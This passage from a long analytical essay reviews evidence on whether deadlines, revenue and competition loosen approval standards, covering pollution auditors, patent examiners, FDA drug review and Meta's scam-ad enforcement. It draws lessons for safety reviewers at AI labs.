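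An approver who is only learning can have good reasons to loosen its standards repeatedly. The regulator in Carpenter's model is strictest early in a review, when it knows least. As its uncertainty shrinks, it has less to gain from waiting, so it accepts a higher estimate of danger than it would have at the start. A lab that begins with tight restrictions on a new kind of agent and relaxes them as it gathers experience may be doing the same thing. The regulator in McClellan's model also lowers its approval standard without raising it again, to keep a company testing.

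The test can also miss pressure that is present. An approver who gives in to pressure in ordinary weeks may still tighten the rules after a public accident, and that one change would make the record look balanced. Written rules can also stay the same while reviewers become more willing to waive them. The list of rule changes would then be empty, and one would have to look at the individual decisions.

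### Whether a second reviewer agrees

A company can give the same requests to a second reviewer who doesn't know what the first one decided and won't hear from the people who want approval. Suppose that, out of 200 requests, the first reviewer approves 20 that the second refuses, and refuses 5 that the second approves. If they were equally strict and made different mistakes, the two kinds of disagreement should be about equally common. A split of 20 to 5 suggests that the first reviewer is more lenient.

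The disagreement doesn't show which reviewer is right. The second reviewer loses nothing by refusing and may be too strict, so the company also has to find out what happened with the 20 disputed approvals. Both reviewers may also be wrong, especially if the team that wants the capability wrote the file they both read.

Hiding the requesting team's name from the second reviewer keeps the team from applying pressure, but it also hides the team's track record, which gave Carpenter's regulator a good reason to be faster. Without that record, the second reviewer would be stricter than the first with familiar teams, even if the first had judged them perfectly. One solution is to hide the name but supply the record.

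With automatic review, the company can run last year's reviewing model on this year's requests. If both versions approve more than before, the requests have probably become safer. If only the new version does, either the standard has changed or the new model is better at recognising harmless requests. People would have to examine the cases where the two versions disagree to find out which.

### Auditors chosen by the polluters

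Leaver's evidence on electricity regulators came from comparing states, which differ in many ways besides the length of a commissioner's term. Changing the pressure on some approvers at random gives cleaner evidence. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment that did this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting factories must have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. The factory normally chooses and pays the auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

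The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. At about half of them, the researchers assigned the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a fifth of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. In the second year, more accurate auditors earned more. The other factories kept the old system, and the engineers checked a sample of those near the end of the experiment.

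Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the limit for soot and dust, but the engineers' repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Without the repeat measurements, the factories might have seemed to be cleaning up just enough to comply. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance, and the new system cut that to about 5%.

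Learning can't explain this difference, because factories were assigned to the new system at random. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their reports were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at the factories that did not choose or pay them, so the new system did not simply attract more honest people. When Duflo and colleagues repeated this comparison using the gap between each auditor's reading and the engineers' reading, the result pointed the same way but was less certain.

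The new system changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from independent pay and how much from the checks. The pay for accuracy seems to have had its own effect, since reported pollution jumped at these factories when that pay began.

An AI company's security reviewer is less exposed to pressure than a Gujarat auditor. The product team usually can't replace the reviewer with someone more agreeable, although a manager they share might. The reviewer also has a salary, whereas an auditor who measured everything properly might lose money on the job. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pressure can corrupt approval, but the effect probably isn't the same size at an AI company. The auditors also don't appear to have become more lenient over time, since the pollution they reported under the old system stayed roughly level for two years.

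### Patent examiners with less time

Patent examiners are more like a lab's approvers, since they are employees and the applicants do not choose them. They search earlier inventions and decide whether an application describes something new enough to deserve a patent. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, use a US patent office rule that gives examiners less time for each application each time they are promoted. An examiner of artificial-intelligence patents gets 45 hours per application at the lowest grade in the study and 23 at the highest.

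The data cover 1.4 million applications and about 9,000 examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so senior examiners don't simply receive the better ones. Frakes and Wasserman followed the same people through their careers and found that they granted more patents after each of these promotions. Across all the promotions, the grant rate rose by between 10 and 19 percentage points, depending on how the analysis treated years of experience. Examiners also searched less and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take a lot of time to justify.

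Examiners gain experience as they rise through the grades, but promotions and years of service don't move in step, so the study can separate the effect of promotion on the grant rate from the effect of learning. The grant rate jumps at a promotion and eventually falls if the examiner stays in the same grade. By the ninth year in the top grade, it is more than 5 points lower than on arrival. Experience seems to teach examiners how to build a good case for rejection, while promotion leaves them less time to do it. This pattern comes from examiners who stayed in a grade for years, so it may not hold for those who rose quickly.

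The added patents also look worse. After a promotion that cut their time, examiners granted patents that were less likely to succeed at the European and Japanese patent offices, which apply similar standards and spend more on each application. This comparison combines two of the tests, using the foreign offices as second reviewers and checking whether the added approvals do worse.

Promotion also changes supervision and pay. In the top grades, examiners begin to sign off on their own decisions, so the loss of supervision could explain part of the rise in grants there. But grants also rise at lower promotions, where supervision stays the same. Pay is an unlikely cause, because examiners also get raises within a grade, and their grant rates do not keep rising with those raises. According to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019), the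 two researchers estimated that doubling examination time would cut the overall grant rate by 19 points. That is about as large as the biggest rise they found over a series of promotions that roughly halved examiners' time.

The patent office also has a financial reason to grant patents. Wasserman testified to the US Senate that examination fees cover less than half the cost of examining, and that the office makes up most of the difference from fees it collects only if it grants a patent. Similarly, an AI company earns money from a model only if it releases the model. But the patent fees don't depend on the examiner's grade, so they don't explain the jumps at promotion.

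Patent offices and AI companies may differ mainly in what happens when a reviewer runs out of time. The law presumes that an invention deserves a patent, so an examiner must grant one unless they can find and explain a reason to refuse. A lab has a similar rule if it lets a launch go ahead unless a reviewer objects by a deadline. The patent results are a poorer guide to what overwork would do at a lab that requires a signature for every launch.

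### Inspection stations with more rivals

A lab can also pressure its approvers because it fears losing customers. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied private garages in New York that test car emissions, where this fear is easy to measure. The state fixes the price of the test. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to that garage the next year, and the garage may lose repair work worth far more than the test.

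The study used 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. It compared cars of the same make and model and accounted for age, mileage and neighbourhood. Each extra station within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Only 7% of cars fail, so Bennett and colleagues estimate that one more rival leads a station to pass about one in every 100 cars that should fail. The first rival seems to matter roughly three times as much.

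Rivals weren't assigned to stations at random, so areas with more stations might have had better cars or more skilled mechanics, but three findings make that explanation less likely. Rivals had a clear effect on the results for older cars but almost none for cars built from 2001 onwards, whose stricter test rules make cheating harder. They also had almost no effect for luxury cars, whose owners rarely shop around. New stations, which needed customers most, responded to rivals about four times as strongly as established ones.

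The inspectors earn hourly wages and rarely take bribes, so they gain little directly from passing a bad car. Yet earlier research found that inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new station. An employer that fears losing customers can evidently make its staff more lenient without paying them for each approval. A safety reviewer at an AI lab with a strong competitor is in a similar position and could face the same kind of pressure. However, the study compares stations that have few rivals with stations that have many, and does not show whether an individual station becomes more lenient over time.

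Some stations only inspect vehicles that belong to their own organisation, such as a police department or an electricity company. They did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby, which fits the idea that public garages did so for fear of losing customers. They are also a rare example of organisations approving their own equipment, and this did not produce more passes here. With no other station nearby, they passed similar vehicles about 4 percentage points less often than the public garages did. This may be because working vehicles are in worse condition, or because the organisation has to pay if its vehicle breaks down later.

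### Two teams at a rating agency

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay, and the borrower often pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Griffin and Tang (2011) of one agency where two teams judged bundles of loans sold to investors. The internal surveillance team was more accurate than the business-oriented team that produced the ratings, and the gap in accuracy helped predict later downgrades.

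Of these cases, this one most resembles a product team and a safety team at the same AI company, because both groups had the same employer and worked on the same products. The later downgrades also suggest that the surveillance team was more accurate, not just stricter. But nobody assigned staff or information to the teams at random, so the surveillance team may have been more accurate partly because it knew more.

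## Did deadlines and fees loosen drug approval?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Its reviewers are salaried civil servants who gain nothing from a drug's sales, so they are more like a safety team at an AI lab than like the Gujarat auditors, whom the factories paid. In 1992, Congress gave the agency deadlines and let it charge drug companies fees. Researchers can look for signs that these changes made the agency more lenient, because they have approval dates going back to 1950 and can check what happened to each drug after it went on sale.

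### How the agency reviews a drug

A company usually tests a new drug on people for five to ten years before applying for approval, and about 90% of the drugs that enter these trials are never approved. The application can run to 100,000 pages. The agency's specialists check the results and may consult an advisory committee of outside experts, whose votes do not bind the agency. Companies submit 100 to 150 applications a year, and about 60% are approved, according to *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020).

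The agency also decides the dose, which patients the drug is for, and what warnings go on the label. A hurried reviewer might approve a dangerous drug, or might approve a useful drug at an unsafe dose or without a warning it needs. In the second case, a careful reviewer would also have approved the drug, but at a safer dose or with the needed warning.

Before 1992, critics complained more about how slowly the agency approved drugs than about which drugs it refused. Reviews averaged 33 months in 1991. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies would pay for more reviewers, and the agency promised to meet deadlines. It would act on 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of priority applications, for drugs that promise a significant advance, within six. In 1997, Congress cut the standard deadline to 10 months, phased in by 2002. By 2001 the average review took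 19 months. This is longer than the deadline because the deadline applies to a single round of review, and a company that has to supply more evidence starts another round.

*Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review* (Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues, 2007) explains why this design might produce a rush of decisions just before the deadline. In the eleventh month of a 12-month review, the agency can still meet its target by deciding soon, but by the thirteenth the application counts as late and finishing it quickly no longer helps. The law also expires every five years, so the agency needs a good record on deadlines when it asks Congress to renew the fees.

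The agency can meet the deadline by either approving or refusing a drug. Janet Woodcock, then its head of drug evaluation, made this point in 2008 when she denied that deadlines affected safety.

### Approvals in the last two months

Woodcock was responding to *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, which Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They used approval times from 1950 to 2004 for all new molecular entities, which are drugs with an active ingredient the agency had not approved before. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?*, approvals after 1992 clustered in the two months before the deadline, which had not happened in the previous four decades. A drug was 2.7 times as likely to be approved in those two months as in the two months after.

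Drugs approved close to the deadline also had more safety problems. The agency approved 313 drugs between 1993 and 2004, 97 of them within two months of the deadline. About 14% of those 97 later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most severe kind, compared with 3% of the other 216. According to CTV News, the drugs approved near the deadline included the diabetes drug Rezulin, the cholesterol drug Baycol and Vioxx, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks. Carpenter warned against reading much into any one of these cases, since nobody could show that two more months of review would have made the difference.

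According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the agency replied that its own database showed different approval times. Woodcock called the deadlines "guidelines", and a spokesperson said that managers had permission to miss one if necessary. That permission dated from early 2008, so it is weak evidence of how managers behaved in the years the study covered.

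Some of the agency's objections were right. In July 2008, Carpenter admitted that the team had left out four or five black box warnings, though he said the agency's records had also missed some. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures, which also cover an extra year:

| Version | Severe problems, approved just before the deadline | Severe problems, other drugs |
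| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2008 | 14% of 97 drugs | 3% of 216 drugs |
| July 2008 | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The correction mostly affected the comparison group, where the number of drugs with severe problems rose from about 7 to about 11. Drugs approved just before the deadline now had severe problems at about three times the rate of the others, instead of more than four times. If nothing else distinguished the two groups, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But it amounts to only about nine drugs in 13 years, since about 13 of the 88 last-minute approvals had severe problems and about 4 would have had them at the others' rate.

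### Were those drugs riskier to begin with?

Reviewers probably approve simple cases early, so the drugs still waiting near the deadline may be the difficult ones. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found that the last-minute drugs were no more likely than others to be the first of their kind or to have gone to an advisory committee, and they did not treat diseases that put more people in hospital. The late approvals are stronger evidence against this explanation. If difficulty explained the problems, drugs approved after the deadline should have had the most, but they had fewer than those approved just before it.

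*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2011) extended the data to 2008 and again found the bunching, among 1,034 drugs. A priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth, and the approval rate fell sharply after the deadline. Before 1992, approvals had been slower in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth. For standard drugs, the peak moved from the twelfth month to the tenth after Congress moved the deadline, a shift that is hard to explain except by the deadline itself. The fall after the tenth month was too small to be statistically clear.

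The evidence on safety is less certain. Among 337 drugs, those approved in the last two months before the deadline had about three times the odds of a later black box warning and seven times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The analysis adjusted for the disease, the year, the drug's novelty and priority, and the company's number of previous approvals. But withdrawals are rare, so a few drugs can change the second figure a lot.

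Agency economists Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed these results too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they reported errors in the data and said the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. When they corrected the errors and added the missing factors, the link between deadlines and safety was no longer statistically significant, and it changed with the method. They worked for the agency being criticized, but they had been partly right in 2008.

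A third team, Nicholas Downing and colleagues, studied later approvals in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (2017), which followed 222 drugs that the agency approved between 2001 and 2010. Those approved close to a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, with a plausible range from 1.2 to 3.1. The team defined safety events more broadly, counting milder public warnings as well as withdrawals and boxed warnings, and 32% of all the drugs had at least one (Healio, 2017).

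The evidence therefore still supports the bunching, but not the original comparison of 14% with 3%. A doubling is a more cautious estimate of the safety gap than the sevenfold figure for withdrawals, though the agency's economists would not accept even a doubling as established.

Fast reviews alone do not appear to make drugs less safe. In Downing's data, drugs that the agency reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of safety events, perhaps because they were easy cases. The economist Henry Grabowski and the physician Richard Wang found no link between the length of a review and serious side effects from 1993 to 2003, once they allowed for other factors. Carpenter claims only that reviewers make worse decisions when they need more time than the deadline allows and rush to meet it anyway. An average over all reviews could easily hide such an effect.

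The evidence also doesn't show that reviewers approved drugs they should have refused. None of these studies includes refusals. Carpenter and colleagues left them out because the agency doesn't publish consistent data on them, so nobody can say whether refusals also bunched before the deadline, as they would if reviewers were just finishing their work. Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage came at the end of the process, when reviewers settle the label and consult outside experts. Under the deadlines, fewer drugs went to an advisory committee before approval. If this is right, more time would often have led to the same approval with better warnings.

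### The December rush

Approvers also hurry when no law requires it. Cohen and colleagues collected drug approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea from 1980 onwards, and found that almost 19% fell in December, compared with about 8% if approvals were spread evenly. Approvals also rose at the end of each month. They rose in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving and in the Asian countries in the week before the Lunar New Year, but neither rose before the other's holiday. The countries have different official deadlines, and the FDA's budget year ends in September, so Cohen and colleagues conclude that reviewers like to finish pending work before a break.

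Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported side effects than other drugs for the same disease approved in the same year. The excess was larger in years when an unusually high share of approvals fell in December. Drugs whose official deadline fell in December, regardless of when the agency approved them, had no more side effects than the rest, so companies don't seem to have caused the excess by holding back their weakest applications for a busy month.

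Counts of side effects depend on how many people take a drug, and doctors report only some of the cases they see. Cohen and colleagues got similar results in the United States when they adjusted for each drug's sales. They also estimated that rushed approvals caused between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. For that estimate, they assumed that the drugs caused the extra reported deaths, which the reports cannot establish, and they left out the patients whom earlier approval helped.

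A reviewer in a hurry could finish applications by refusing them. Cohen and colleagues suggest that reviewers lean towards approval instead, partly because refused applicants complain, as in Prendergast's model, and partly because officials and journalists count approvals as output. The agency also approves most applications, so approval may become the default.

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects*, an FDA spokesperson replied that almost 40% of approvals came in December during the 1980s and up to 1992, but that the share for new molecular entities had since dropped to about 12%. Deadlines under the 1992 law run from the date of each application, which spreads the work over the year. So the law may have created a rush before each deadline while shrinking the one in December.

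### Was faster approval still worth it?

The law could still be worthwhile even if last-minute approvals had more problems, because patients also suffer while they wait for a drug that works. Tomas Philipson and colleagues tried to weigh the two effects in the working paper *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, an early version of their 2008 article. They estimated that quicker access under the law saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs submitted under the law and later withdrawn as unsafe led to the loss of at most 56,000 years.

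The gain is at least three times the loss, but the two figures are different kinds of measurement. Philipson and colleagues calculated the gain by estimating what faster approval was worth in money to patients and companies, then converting that amount into years of life. Their estimate of the loss counts only withdrawn drugs, so it leaves out any harm from drugs that stayed on sale with a new warning. Even if the true loss were twice as large, the law's gain would still exceed it.

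The extra staff may account for much of the benefit. The agency's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, and a larger staff can review drugs faster without being less careful. Carpenter argued in 2008 that Congress should rely less on deadlines and more on hiring. Philipson's comparison is between having both fees and deadlines and having neither, so it can't show whether fees alone would have worked as well.

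In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat asked how strict the approval standard should be. A conventional trial accepts a 2.5% chance that a drug that does nothing will pass. They weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one, using data on how much death and disability each disease causes. They calculated that the best limit was about 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and had no good treatment, and a little over 1% for prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly.

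These limits depend on assumptions about side effects and about how many drugs work, but the reasoning is the same as for the approver's limit *B*/(*B* + *H*). Where refusing a drug does more harm, the approver should accept more risk. On this view, the agency could be too strict with some drugs and too lenient with others. A deadline is a poor way to correct that, since it loosens the review of whichever drugs happen to be pending.

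### Less evidence for each approval

Deadlines change when the agency decides. To see whether it also came to accept weaker evidence, one can look at the pivotal trials, the main studies on which an approval rests. In *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* (2020), Audrey Zhang and colleagues compared three periods. These are the results for the 293 approved uses with complete records:

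| Evidence behind the approval | 1995–1997 | 2005–2007 | 2015–2017 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At least two pivotal trials | 80.6% | 60.3% | 52.8% |
| Only trials without a comparison group | 4.0% | 12.7% | 17.0% |
| At least one trial of six months or longer | 25.8% | 34.9% | 46.2% |

Repeating a trial is a strong safeguard against approving a useless drug. If such a drug has a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial, it has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two independent ones. A trial without a comparison group provides even weaker evidence than a single controlled trial, because it doesn't show how similar patients would have fared without the drug.

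The longer trials are evidence against looser standards. The typical number of patients did not change significantly, and neither did the share of approvals that relied only on surrogate measures, such as a blood test or tumour size, instead of how long patients lived or how they felt. So the agency came to ask for fewer trials, but those it accepted were not uniformly worse.

The kinds of drugs being approved also changed. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* (Mitra-Majumdar, Gunter and colleagues, 2022) found that the 49 drugs approved in 2020 rested on 75 pivotal trials, about one and a half per drug. More than a quarter of those trials compared patients with past or outside cases, and this was much more common for cancer drugs. If companies develop more drugs for cancer and rare diseases, the average evidence for a new drug will get weaker even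 if the agency holds each kind of drug to the same standard as before.

Congress also openly loosened the rule. The 1997 law that shortened the deadline allowed the agency to approve a drug on one good trial plus supporting evidence, so some of the decline reflects a decision by legislators, whether or not reviewers' judgement also changed. The table starts after 1992, so it can't show how the fees and deadlines affected the standard.

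### Eteplirsen and aducanumab

In two famous cases, the staff who examined the evidence maintained their objections, but officials above them approved the drug. Both drugs went through accelerated approval, which lets the agency accept a surrogate measure if the company promises a further trial to confirm that patients benefit.

Eteplirsen is a drug for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal disease in which the body makes almost none of a muscle protein called dystrophin. The main trial, run by the company Sarepta, had 12 patients. In a later group, the drug raised dystrophin from 0.16% of the normal level to 0.44%. The agency's reviewers doubted that so small a rise could help. At a public meeting in April 2016, dozens of patients and relatives asked for approval, but the advisory committee voted 7 to 6 that the evidence did not support it even under the accelerated rules.

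Woodcock approved the drug that September. Ellis Unger, a senior official who had sided with the reviewers, appealed to the commissioner, Robert Califf, who let her decision stand. According to the agency's published record of the dispute, Woodcock had warned colleagues that without an approval Sarepta might be unable to pay for further research on this drug and similar ones. In McClellan's model, that risk is a legitimate reason to lower the standard for approval, but the model also assumes that the approver gets more evidence in return. Sarepta was supposed to finish the confirming trial by 2021, but the trial was still running in 2024 while the company sold the drug. European regulators refused eteplirsen in 2018 after looking at much the same evidence. In November 2025, Sarepta reported that a trial of two sister drugs, which the FDA had approved on similar grounds, had missed its main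 goal.

Biogen's drug aducanumab removes the protein amyloid from the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen stopped both of its large trials in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested they would fail. With more data, it later found that one trial showed a small benefit at the highest dose, while the other showed none. In November 2020, the committee considered whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten of the 11 advisers said no and the other was uncertain. The agency's statisticians also objected.

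The agency approved the drug in June 2021. Its leaders relied on the fall in amyloid, which they judged reasonably likely to help patients, although the committee had not voted on that argument. Three advisers resigned. European regulators recommended refusing the drug, and in 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to pay for it only within clinical trials. Biogen abandoned aducanumab in January 2024 and stopped the trial meant to confirm its benefit, so the trial will never show whether the drug helped. Lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, later slowed patients' decline modestly, which makes the officials' reasoning look more plausible than it did in 2021.

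European regulators provided a second review, and both times they sided with the FDA's staff. But these two cases are notorious because they were unusual, so they can't show how often senior officials overrule their reviewers, or how often the officials are right when they do. The cases still show that careful reviewers offer limited protection if someone else makes the final decision, as the chief executive does under OpenAI's safety framework.

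### One trial and a two-month review

The agency's leaders have since loosened the general rules as well. In June 2025 they announced a priority voucher, which promises a company a decision within one to two months instead of the usual 10 to 12. To qualify, a company has to serve a national priority, such as meeting an unmet medical need or moving manufacturing to the United States. Companies could later qualify by lowering prices too. A drug can therefore get the shortest review for reasons unrelated to how easy it is to judge. The agency can still take longer if the evidence is ambiguous or the application incomplete, and much will depend on whether reviewers are willing to do so.

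In February 2026 the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, and his deputy Vinay Prasad wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the agency would by default ask for one pivotal trial instead of two. They argued that one well-designed trial, together with current knowledge of how a drug works, usually gives enough assurance. Nearly half of approvals already rested on fewer than two trials, so the change partly brought the stated rule into line with practice. But the new default also affects companies that would otherwise have run a second trial.

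Better science or an overly strict older standard could justify such a change. It is too early to judge the change by its results. Of the drugs in Downing's data that had safety problems, half had them emerge more than 4.2 years after approval, so a fair comparison for drugs approved in 2026 won't be possible until the 2030s.

### Deadlines, fees, patients and politicians

The fees can't explain the bunching, because the agency depends on them just as much in the fifth month of a review as in the ninth. People often blame them because they make the agency depend on the companies it regulates. By 2008 they paid for about half of the $680 million it spent on reviewing new drugs. But a company owes the application fee when it applies, so the agency doesn't lose the money by refusing a drug, unlike the patent office, which earns much of its income only from patents it grants. Still, if the fees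 made reviewers slightly more lenient all the time, none of these studies would detect it.

Deadlines have had the clearest effect on drug approval, and they seem to work mostly through embarrassment. Carpenter told Harvard Magazine that the main consequence of missing one is criticism from investors, financial analysts and patients' groups, who start commenting as the date approaches. A publicly announced launch date at an AI lab would then create similar pressure, even if nobody loses a bonus when it slips.

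Patients' demands are harder to classify as pressure. A dying patient who would accept a large risk gives the approver accurate information about the harm of refusing a drug, and the calculations by Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat give that information proper weight. But the demand doesn't make the drug more likely to work. Carpenter and colleagues quote an AIDS activist who had campaigned for faster approval and later regretted that toxic drugs had reached the market without rigorous evidence that they helped.

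Surveys of the agency's staff suggest that some pressure also comes from inside. In a survey published by the US health department's inspector general in 2003, reviewers complained that they had too little time and that the agency rushed to finish labels. About 18% said they had felt pressure to approve a drug despite reservations. Just under half of those who received the survey replied, so if everyone who felt pressure answered, the share among all recipients would be between 8% and 9%. In 2006, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, surveyed the agency's scientists more widely. About 18% of those who replied said that someone had asked them, for non-scientific reasons, to leave out or change technical information or conclusions, and about 60% knew of cases in which political appointees had interfered improperly. Only 17% of the scientists replied, and those with grievances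 may have been more likely to reply.

Neither survey shows whether the pressure changed a decision. In the eteplirsen case, outsiders can at least see who disagreed and why, because Unger wrote down his objections and the agency published them with the approval.

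## Did revenue and growth targets loosen content moderation?

Large social media platforms should be a closer comparison to AI labs than drug regulators are. The FDA does not sell the drugs it approves, but the people who decide what a platform's users may post and what advertisers may promote work for the company that profits from those posts and ads. Platforms also divide the work in much the same way as AI labs. A policy team writes the rules, and integrity teams, which some companies call trust and safety, enforce them with automated systems and human moderators. Product teams are responsible for user numbers and launch speed, and sales teams are responsible for advertising revenue. Platforms publish little about their content decisions, and most of the evidence comes from leaks.

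### Meta's limit on lost revenue

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns almost all its revenue from advertising. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reprints the two reporters' stories from late 2025, which describe internal Meta documents from the previous four years. Late in 2024, Meta's staff estimated that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in 10.1% of that year's revenue, or about $16 billion. Stone, the company's spokesman, called this estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was lower, but declined to give it.

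In the first half of 2025, the team that vets suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million out of $90 billion. The manager in charge urged caution and wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Stone replied that the figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit.

The allowance counted revenue from scam ads the team correctly blocked as well as from honest ads it blocked by mistake. A limit on mistakes alone would have encouraged the team to choose its targets carefully. But if this limit was binding, the team would have had to leave known fraudsters alone once it had used up its allowance.

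It is hard to say how tight the limit was. The $135 million is about 4% of what Meta earned every six months from the scam ads that carried the most legal risk. But when Meta blocks an ad, another advertiser's ad can take its place, so the company loses less than the blocked advertiser would have paid. The published documents don't show whether the team ever reached the limit.

Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems were at least 95% certain of fraud. Under the formula for an approver's limit, *B*/(*B* + *H*), this threshold is right only if banning an honest advertiser does 19 times as much damage as leaving a fraudster in place. That seems unlikely when the fraudster may take somebody's savings, although a lower threshold would ban more honest businesses. Suspicious advertisers below the threshold had to pay more to win ad auctions. According to Stone, tests of this penalty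 showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower revenue, so Meta was not simply making more money from suspected fraudsters.

Meta gave large advertisers more chances than small ones. It blocked a small advertiser only after at least eight flags for financial fraud, while some large accounts could collect more than 500 strikes without being removed. Large advertisers run more ads and so will attract more mistaken strikes, which might justify some of the difference, but this doesn't explain Meta's treatment of Beijing Tengze, one of its 200 largest advertisers. In 2024, Meta found that more than half of the company's ads broke its rules against deception, and responded by charging it more. Meta says it later cut ties with the company.

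The vetting team's superiors had their own financial reason to be lenient. Staff expected fines of up to $1 billion over scam ads, but Meta earned $3.5 billion every six months from the legally riskiest ones. According to the November 2024 document that compared these figures, the company's leaders had decided to do more vetting only when regulators were about to act. Stone denies that this was the policy. If the document is accurate, the pressure came from the people who set the team's rules, so a reviewer could not have escaped it by resisting the sales staff.

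These documents show that Meta planned to tighten enforcement, but slowly enough to protect its revenue. They don't show that enforcement became steadily looser. In 2022, staff were already complaining about a "lack of investment" in automated scam detection. By late 2024, executives planned to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, and to 5.8% in 2027. Pressure that delays tightening can do as much harm as pressure that loosens a rule, but it would not show up as a looser rule.

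### The China advertising team

Meta's handling of Chinese advertisers looks more like loosening. China blocks Facebook and Instagram, but Chinese companies can advertise on them to people abroad. They paid Meta more than $18 billion in 2024. Staff calculated that about 19% of this money came from ads for scams, illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content. Meta set up a team to deal with the problem, and the share fell to 9% in the second half of 2024.

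Late that year, the team was asked to pause its work. A document attributes the request to an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg). Meta then disbanded the team. It also lifted a freeze on new Chinese ad agencies to "unlock" revenue. By the middle of 2025, banned ads had risen from 9% back to about 16% of Chinese revenue. At the 2024 level of sales, that increase is worth about $1.3 billion a year.

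Meta disputes this account. Stone told Reuters that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg did not order its disbanding. According to Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, Stone also said that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts against scams worldwide instead of in specific markets, and that the teams had doubled their target for reducing scams. Moving staff from one country to worldwide work could be sensible if they would prevent more harm that way. But Chinese advertisers accounted for roughly a quarter of the scam and banned-product ads on Meta's platforms, so it is not obvious where else the staff would have been more useful.

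The decision also does not look like a response to reassuring evidence. Half the advertising from newly verified agencies broke Meta's safety rules, and Meta says this is why it restored the freeze on them in late 2024. But in February 2025, managers dropped the goal of making Chinese ads as clean as those from other countries and aimed only to keep China's share of global harm from rising.

An exchange in May 2025 shows that revenue pressure reached Meta's enforcement staff. Staff had found 800 Chinese advertising accounts that had run $28 million of rule-breaking ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with special protection, under which flagged ads stay online until a person reviews them. When one employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed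 closing accounts that made up only $2.8 million of the monthly spending, and wanted to check first that ad growth staff would not object. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said that the figures were not final and that the company had removed many dozens of accounts.

Horwitz also tested the protection himself. He used resellers with access to such accounts to place ads that asked whether people wanted to earn 10% a week. The ads ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 users. The test was small, but it doesn't depend on leaked documents.

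Rob Leathern, who once led Meta's work on business integrity, told Lazarus that the company could drop the agencies whose advertisers break the rules most often. This would cost little to administer, and Meta's main expense would be the lost sales.

### Extra reviews for prominent accounts

In 2013, Facebook also began a programme called cross-check, which gives certain accounts extra reviews before moderators remove a post. Facebook's *Policy Advisory Opinion Request* (2021) says the programme was meant to prevent mistaken removals, for example of a journalist's report from a war zone, and that it helped manage relationships with business partners.

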